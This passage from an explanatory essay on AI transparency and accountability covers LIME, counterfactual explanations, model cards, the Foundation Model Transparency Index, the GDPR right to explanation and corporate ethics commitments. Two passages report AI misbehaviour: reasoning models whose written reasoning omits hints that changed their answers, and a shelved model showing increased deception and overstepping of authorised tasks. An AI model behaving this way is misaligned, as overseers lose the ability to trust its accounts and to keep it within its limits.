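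1. Perturb the input. LIME makes altered copies of her application, replacing her income, her time in the job, or both with a typical customer's (£45,000 and five years).
2. Query the model. It runs each copy through the bank's model and records the risk.
3. Weight the copies. Those most like the real application count most. Here, each changed fact halves the weight.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME looks for a short formula that comes close to the bank's model, especially on the copies with the most weight.

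In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

summed over the copies z. Here f(z) is the answer from the bank's model, g(z) is the answer from the simple one, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as using too many facts. The weight π(z) is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

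| Income | Years in job | Risk, bank's model | Weight | Risk, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 38% |
| £30,000 | 5 | 17% | 0.5 | 21% |
| £45,000 | 1 | 12% | 0.5 | 16% |
| £45,000 | 5 | 7% | 0.25 | −1% |

The best-fitting formula starts at −1%, adds 22 percentage points for the low income, and adds 17 for the short time in the job. The bank could therefore tell her that both facts counted against her and that income counted more.

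The formula is close to the bank's model for her own application but less accurate for applications that differ more from hers, where it gives an impossible negative risk. For someone with the higher income and one year in the job, it puts the risk at 16%, just above the bank's limit, although the bank's model would have approved that person. LIME's weights are a reasonable guide to what mattered in her case, but they can be wrong about what would have changed the decision.

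In practice LIME uses thousands of altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction in under three seconds for one kind of model, and in about ten minutes for a large image classifier. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew the true reasons for each prediction, and it found more than 90% of the features that mattered. However, LIME can only explain an image's label by pointing to patches of the picture, so it can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

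### A counterfactual explanation of the same refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people which change to the facts would have led to a different result. Ideally this is the smallest such change. To find it, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

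where x is the real application and y′ is the desired result. The computer raises λ until the model's answer is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the change in each fact, divided by how much that fact typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation).

Suppose this typical variation is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job. The applicant's risk would fall to 15% if she earned £42,000, a distance of 12,000/10,000 = 1.2. It would also fall to 15% if she kept her present income and had been in the job for six years, a distance of 5/2 = 2.5. The first distance is smaller, so the bank would tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £42,000.

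The closest change is not always the most useful one, since the applicant may find it easier to wait five years than to raise her income by 40%. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several possible changes. Their method also treats the facts as independent, but if she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job goes back to zero, and the bank might refuse her again.

The choice of distance matters too. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a distance that ignored the different scales of these variables, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of −1.6. A distance weighted to account for scale gave sensible answers and revealed that the model used race. For example, a Black student's predicted grade would have been average if the exam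 score had been 33.5 "and you were 'white'". The same model predicted the white students' grades, but none of their counterfactuals mentioned race, so the absence of race from a counterfactual is not evidence that it had no effect.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

The first tests of LIME were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first. After the whole group saw which parts of each picture LIME had picked out, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

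Another test used two models that classified online posts as Christian or atheist. The first classified 94% of the posts in its test set correctly but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages, because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" in the message headers. The second, trained without many of those words, scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the new pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first model, which did worse on new pages. Most of the people recruited online for the test, who were not experts in machine learning, chose the second after reading explanations.

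In both tests, common sense was enough to recognize the fault once someone pointed it out. The students saw only a bad classifier, so the result cannot show whether explanations would have made them reject a good one.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested a remedy that the 2010s principles had recommended, a model simple enough to read directly. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model used two or eight facts and whether participants could see its formula.

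People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did. They would have done better to follow them more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were on average.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had, so the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, in which participants gave their own estimates before they were shown the model. The effect returned in the fourth experiment, except when a message told people that the flat had an unusual combination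 of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat itself. This explanation fits all four results, though the message in the fourth experiment also told people where to look, which would have helped them whatever the cause of their mistakes. The participants were members of the public, not loan officers or doctors, and they used one kind of model for one task. But the experiments were large, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so the result is good evidence against assuming that a visible formula helps users catch errors.

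The same formula did help the researchers, who could read it and so knew which flat the model would misprice. People looking for faults, as the graduate students were, can use an explanation to find them, but people trying to price a flat or approve a loan have less attention to give to faults.

A model's size also affects how well people can follow it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's answer by hand and to predict how a change in the input would alter it. All the models were of types that researchers usually consider interpretable, but participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

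Professionals also make mistakes with explanations. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The ten practitioners in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) did better with a different tool. Most answered questions successfully, but they struggled with the statistical concepts behind the tool. The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users.

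Language models can now write fluent explanations of their own answers, but these can leave out a fact that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates apply to the hints in that experiment. LIME avoids this kind of omission because it measures how the output changes and does not rely on the model's own account.

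### What developers leave out of model cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed nine sections, covering basic facts about the model, its intended uses, the groups and conditions that might affect its results, how its developers measured performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical issues, and any remaining warnings and advice. The most important part of the proposal was that results should be broken down by group. If Microsoft had published such a card for its face-analysis product, buyers could have seen its high error rate for darker-skinned women before *Gender Shades* reported it. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the two original example cards were for a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

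Datasheets serve a similar purpose for data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a datasheet has more than fifty questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question, listed in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), is whether the developers obtained personal data directly from the people concerned or through third parties. To answer it, IBM would have had to disclose that its face photographs came from Flickr.

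Good datasheets take a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for only three popular data sets, including COMPAS, and uses a shorter format for the rest because full datasheets would have required too many resources.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined how developers fill in model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In October 2022 the site had 74,970 models. The 32,111 (43%) that had cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched every card for keywords that indicated each section.

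| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had made a model and seldom how well it worked or where it failed. Only 15.4% of the cards had an evaluation section, and by the researchers' topic analysis, only 26.9% of those sections contained performance results, or about 4% of all cards. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which the original proposal was meant to prevent.

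A keyword search can miss a section with unusual wording, and it does not check the accuracy of what a developer wrote. Many of the models were probably experiments that nobody meant to use for anything important. But more than half of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models also had no evaluation section, which is harder to excuse.

About 85% of the environmental sections (542 of 639) appear to come from software that trains a model and automatically writes part of its card. Developers might also report error rates by group more often if their tools calculated them, though someone would still have to collect test data labelled by group.

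Liang and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but downloads do not measure whether the cards led anyone to use a model more carefully. People affected by a model may never see its card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people subject to a model's decisions.

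### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Unlike model cards, which describe products, the Foundation Model Transparency Index grades the companies behind foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it has published, such as its main sources of licensed data, the computing power it used for training, and its policy on whistleblowers.

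For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to submit reports and searched public sources themselves for six important companies that had not done so. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

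| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The index helped cause the rise in 2024. For the first edition, the researchers used only information that was already public. For the second, they asked companies for reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 items. The public gained from this, but it is weak evidence of what companies would publish if nobody asked.

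Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has since been reversed. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the test became harder. Of its 100 items, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

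The group of companies also changed. Four were scored for the first time and got 14, 14, 26 and 32 points. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the 17-point fall would be roughly half as large.

Company participation and disclosure are better signs of a decline than the average score. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

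IBM's record score of 95 shows that a company can meet nearly all of these demands and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so scored far higher than those that sell to consumers. Corporate customers may be better at insisting on documentation, so the same pressure might not work on a company whose users are consumers.

Scores vary between checklists. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average was 64% of the available points. Meta's small Llama 3.2 models got 74%, while Meta's score in the 2025 index was about half its 2024 score. The two studies covered different models and questions, and neither figure is a general measure of Meta's openness.

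Neither checklist measures a company's conduct. A company earns the same point for publishing a good safety evaluation as a bad one. In the index, it can also earn points for stating that it lacks a piece of information, such as the energy used in training, and naming the supplier that has it.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation may require companies to explain certain automated decisions. People subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding.

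Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the regulation therefore contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. They recommended that companies offer counterfactual explanations anyway. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, so a right to such information is in effect a right to an explanation.

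The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this dispute in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and a second court had to decide what information Dun & Bradstreet should give her. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* reports that an expert appointed by the second court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the values it had assigned to her, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

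The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, though of a different kind. According to the summary in CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm would not be enough, because she would be unlikely to understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

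*The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR* (Palazzo, 2025) calls this the Court's first judgment to recognise the right. The Court did not read the law as Wachter and colleagues had expected, but it accepted the kind of explanation they favoured as one possible way to comply. The experiments on the prices of flats also support the Court's doubts about formulas.

A counterfactual on its own would probably not meet the Court's standard. If the bank tells the loan applicant only that she needed an income of £42,000, she does not learn that it also considered how long she had been in her job. LIME's weights would show both factors, but they describe an approximation of the model, and the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied". A bank would be safest giving her a list of the data it used, a plain explanation of how each item affected her score, and one or more counterfactuals.

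Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is better for applicants than an automatic refusal, though some will have to trust an official's judgment about information they cannot see.

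The right may also become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation. Applicants get their explanations through requests to companies, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that under the proposal companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests they consider abusive or excessive. In July 2026 the proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

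### Whether seeing a system gives people power over it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016) that people can see inside a system and still have no power to change it. Robodebt is a good example because its arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand, yet the scheme ran for about four years.

The best reply comes from Wachter and colleagues, who think explanations should help people act as well as understand, by giving them grounds to contest a decision or showing them how to get a better one next time. If the loan applicant earns £43,000 but the bank has recorded £30,000, she can see from the counterfactual which mistake to correct and that correcting it should get her the loan. She can do this without understanding the model, and a legal right to challenge the decision would oblige the bank to listen.

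This answers the objection when a decision relies on wrong facts, but not when the rule itself is wrong. In the simplified example of the health algorithm, the Black patient missed a place because her predicted cost was too low. An accurate counterfactual would be that she would have got a place if her care had cost more. She could do nothing useful with that, and it would not show that White patients with the same number of illnesses were getting places. Wachter and colleagues accept that large statistical comparisons are probably the best way to find this kind of bias. It took such a comparison to expose the bias in the real algorithm, and the manufacturer then had to agree to change the formula.

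## What principles changed inside companies

Outside researchers exposed the bias in the health algorithm, but only its manufacturer could change the formula. Published principles seemed to improve on this, since a company that followed them would look for such faults itself and fix them before release. It is harder to find out whether companies did this than what they promised. Researchers have run an experiment, interviewed staff, and counted the committees and tools that companies set up. A few companies have also publicly kept or dropped commitments.

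### An experiment with a code of ethics

Besides its 2017 principles on algorithms, the ACM has a general code of ethics for people who work in computing, which it revised in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether seeing the code affects what developers decide.

1. They wrote 21 short scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had described on an online forum.
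2. Nine graduate students tried the scenarios, and the researchers kept 11, generally preferring those on which the students disagreed. An easy dilemma would leave a code nothing to change.
3. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked each to imagine having just joined a fictional company as lead developer.
4. They randomly chose about half of the participants to read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other half read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text.
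5. In each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.
6. The researchers compared the two groups' answers to each scenario, correcting for the number of comparisons.

Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Among professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 43% (21 of 49) were willing to write such software, compared with 38% (21 of 56) of those who had not. In a scenario about copying company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, 84% of each group chose to stay late at the office instead.

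The absence of a significant difference does not prove that the code had no effect. With groups of 49 and 56 people, the standard error of the difference between two percentages near 50% is

√(0.25/49 + 0.25/56) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 points or more, and the correction for multiple comparisons raises that figure further. If the code had persuaded one developer in ten to behave better, McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed it.

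Both groups also read that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of the code adds to a general reminder, which may be little. The scenarios were not specifically about AI, and participants reported only what they would do, with no deadline or manager to worry about. A code might also help in ways the experiment could not measure, for example by giving an employee grounds to refuse an order or a company grounds to discipline someone.

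The experiment repeated, with modifications, a 1998 study of business students that had also found no significant effect. Studies in other fields have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices where there was a code. The ACM experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code does not greatly change their decisions, but it is weak evidence about a code that a company teaches and enforces.

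McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). But the researchers did not randomly choose which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

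### Obstacles to making products fairer

Developers also have to deal with deadlines, targets and missing data. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Many of the interviewees wanted to check their products for bias but lacked suitable methods. Most published methods compare results for different groups, which requires knowing each user's race or sex. Many companies do not have that information. Privacy rules typically prevent companies that make software for American schools from collecting it, so protecting privacy can make it harder to test for fairness. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it.

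Teams also had trouble deciding which groups to check. Customers complained that one image-captioning product recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. Adding more photographs was difficult because nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like. Of the survey respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

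In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, only 21% of respondents said that their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, while 36% answered "not at all". They recruited respondents through contacts and online groups, so people interested in fairness were probably more likely to answer. If so, the true share of teams that gave fairness no priority was higher than 36%.

Even with better tools, practitioners would still have lacked the time to use them. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and found that fairness work usually depended on a few committed individuals. One participant said, "I get paid to go fast", and added that competitors released something new every week. Another felt like "the annoying squeaky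 wheel" for raising concerns, and some worried that doing so would harm their careers.

Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with these practitioners. Most participants liked the idea, because teams find time for official steps and an employee who follows a required procedure is less likely to look like a troublemaker. Others expected managers to tick the boxes without doing the work. In aviation, pilots sometimes skipped or combined checklist items that seemed redundant, and misused checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. The researchers therefore wrote items to prompt discussion and did not set a pass mark. They did not test whether teams that used the checklist made fairer products.

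Much of this work was unpaid. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven did this work outside their official duties, and 14 worked alone. Companies most often acted in response to bad publicity or legal pressure, which fits how Microsoft and IBM updated their products around the time of *Gender Shades*. Some interviewees used this pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?"

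*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains why employees could agree with ethics staff and still not act on their advice. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and identifies three main obstacles.

- **Launches.** Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers judged them by what they released. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive.
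- **Metrics.** Companies set targets such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's team wanted to slow activity on a platform to reduce harm, but had to prove that the company would otherwise lose more money than the change would cost. He did not remember ever seeing evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it.
- **Reorganisations.** Ethics staff without formal authority relied on personal relationships, which companies broke up whenever they rearranged teams. The same intern had three managers in three months.

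Academics had repeatedly criticised one large company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because it was well managed.

Another participant avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This approach makes sense when making a product fairer also makes it better, as with software that mislabels darker-skinned women. It is less useful when the best solution is not to use AI at all, as several participants had concluded about particular features.

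The four studies agree closely and together provide good evidence that these obstacles exist and how they work. They cannot show how common the obstacles are, because the researchers found many participants through personal contacts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. People who work on ethics may also exaggerate how little support they get, and the most dissatisfied may have left or be legally unable to talk.

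Interviews are even weaker evidence about the effect of principles. An engineer who gives up her evenings to fix a biased model might have done the same if her company had published no principles. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without principles, ideally before and after publication, and none of these studies did so.

### How many companies set up committees, courses or tools

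Ohio State University's *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?* describes interviews with 23 managers between 2017 and 2019. The researchers concluded that AI ethics in practice meant setting up management processes to spot and reduce threats more than it meant applying principles. Outsiders can at least look for signs of such processes.

de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, did this for 24 companies that built their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI. He searched the web for evidence of what they had done inside the company.

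| Evidence that de Laat found | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| **Management** | |
| An ethics committee, with or without outside advisers | 8 |
| More diverse teams only | 2 |
| Nothing | 14 |
| **Training and software** | |
| Both training materials and new tools | 5 |
| Training materials only | 4 |
| New tools only | 3 |
| Neither | 12 |

Only eight of the 24 companies (33%) had an ethics committee, but 15 (63%) had taken at least one of the steps in the table. Seven of the other nine, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing on the subject, though they may have done work that they did not disclose.

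Google, Microsoft and IBM were well ahead of the other companies. IBM had released software for about ten methods of reducing bias. Google had a program that let developers compare a model's results across groups and, for a given case, find the most similar one that would get a different answer. This second feature was much like the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. De Laat concluded that accusations of ethics washing did not apply to these three companies.

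That conclusion is too generous, because the tools are evidence that the companies invested in research, but not that their own product teams used the results. Several of Holstein's interviewees, who also worked at major companies, had searched the research on fairness and often found no measure that suited their product. De Laat acknowledges that free tools can also bring in customers for a company's paid services. Of the eight companies with ethics committees, only SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind also had a group of outside advisers, while Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook made the decisions internally.

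Later research suggests that thorough implementation remained unusual. *Doing versus saying* (Bughin, 2024) examined large firms around the world and found that practices varied widely and only a small minority of firms did much. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, compares this with a study of large American companies in the 1990s. Most of those companies had adopted inexpensive measures such as ethics codes, but the extent to which they put them into practice varied greatly. The gap between policy and practice therefore long predates AI ethics, and AI companies probably have it too.

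Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) warns that companies lack the systems and frameworks to introduce AI ethically. The foundation says its data set, developed with UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. De Laat studied only companies with their own AI expertise and a public commitment to responsible AI, so a poorer record in this broader group would not mean that practice had worsened since 2021.

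### Google's principles and the Pentagon

Google is an example of a company whose commitments changed over several years. According to Digital Trends, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking Google to stop working on Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles, which he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He also listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons designed to hurt people and surveillance that violates international norms.

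Google made its decision on Maven before it adopted the principles, so they cannot explain it. A better test of their influence came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The principles may have led Google to give up its chance at the contract, but it is unclear whether it would have stayed in the competition if it had held the certifications.

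The principles also led to routine work. Google reported in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. The report's attendance figure does not measure whether the training changed how they worked, and the experiment with the ACM code is a reason not to assume that it changed much.

### The nine-day advisory council

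On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition and fairness. Its members would be unpaid and meet four times a year, and Google's research teams could ignore their advice. Employees and outside critics objected to some of the members, especially Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

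*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) uses the council as an example of an ethics office that exists mainly for show. It proposes judging ethics offices by their power, using three conditions from research on organisations: the office must help the company deal with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be central to other departments' work. An office that a company could abolish without much disruption has no real power.

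The council fails this test. Even without the dispute over its members, it would have had no way to stop a product. The test is useful because outsiders can observe a company's structure and conduct but can only guess at its intentions. But Biddle and colleagues go too far in treating power as enough to make an ethics office more than symbolic. An office with a veto might use it only to protect the company's reputation, and allow any harm that was unlikely to attract attention.

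### Timnit Gebru's departure

In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades* and *Datasheets for Datasets*. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and the names of the paper's reviewers, and wrote that if Google refused, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

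Gebru says that Google fired her, and that she had not resigned and expected to discuss the matter after her holiday. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline. He also wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google respected her decision to leave. The company had also objected to an email in which she told colleagues that its diversity efforts were achieving nothing. Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

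Neither side disputes that Google's managers could stop its ethics researchers from putting their names to a paper about a technology that was becoming central to its business, and this matters more here than whether Gebru resigned. Dean's objections may have been sincere, since late papers with gaps are common. But Google was judging research that criticised its own products, and outsiders could not see how it treated papers that were equally late but more flattering. The researchers were paid employees with more expertise than the 2019 council, but they had no more power than it did to overrule a manager.

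### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

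Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. According to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025), they cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Google's *Responsible AI* presents the update as part of its regular policy review. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) calls it a broken promise and criticises the new language as vague.

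There is a serious argument for helping democracies defend themselves, and Google's 2018 pledge would have ruled out some ways of doing so. That argument is a weaker reason to drop the limit on surveillance, because a democracy can lead in AI without violating international norms. The new text still refers to international law, but it no longer lists the kinds of products Google won't build. An employee or journalist who learned of a weapons contract could have used the old list to point to a breach, whereas critics would now have to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate".

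In its progress report the following year, Google (2026) wrote that its AI principles continued to guide its work. The same statement could have been true before the change, although the principles now permit different things. Dropping the pledge shows that the limit, which lasted less than seven years, depended on the company's continued agreement, but it does not prove that Google went on to build a weapon.

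### Ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta

Other companies reorganised or closed teams that they had presented as evidence of responsibility. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles. According to news reports, the team had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. In 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

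Biddle and colleagues cite such closures as a reason for suspicion, but their effect is ambiguous. A specialist who joins a product team may gain influence because she is present when the team makes its early decisions, or lose it because her new manager's success depends on launching the product. Ali and colleagues give good reasons to expect a loss of influence where nobody has the authority to delay a launch. Companies rarely publish the data needed to check this, which is how many launches these specialists delayed or changed before and after the move.

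The same lack of information limits what these company histories can show. Journalists hear about resignations and broken pledges, but seldom about the times a team quietly improved a product or a manager ignored a warning. The known cases prove that companies sometimes override or abandon their commitments, but not how often they do.

### Two safety decisions in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed increased deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

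This is a clear case of a company giving up a planned release because of its own safety tests. The practitioners in the interview studies had mostly lacked the power to stop a release, and an internal standard that can stop a flagship product is more than a statement of values. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers do not want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that endangered other people. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so the decision probably caused only a short delay. Outsiders also do not know how many earlier models were released despite similar faults.

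Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in 2023, when it published a policy of pausing the training or release of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research. It also wrote that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that tests for dangerous abilities had produced less clear results than it had expected. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

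The argument about competitors could be correct, because a pause by one of several leading companies might barely reduce the total risk, especially if its customers and researchers moved to a rival. Anthropic was also wise to change the policy openly before a crisis, because the public keeps relying on a promise that a company quietly breaks. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are unlikely to do the same. Whether the change made the world safer depends largely on how other companies and governments would have responded to a pause, which Anthropic assumes but cannot establish.

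Google had also cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge. In both cases a company gave up a commitment that could have put it at a lasting disadvantage, whereas OpenAI kept to a standard that delayed one model. Three decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI's decision conflicts with the interview evidence that ethics staff could seldom delay a launch.

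## The criticism that principles do not bind, and what binding rules have done

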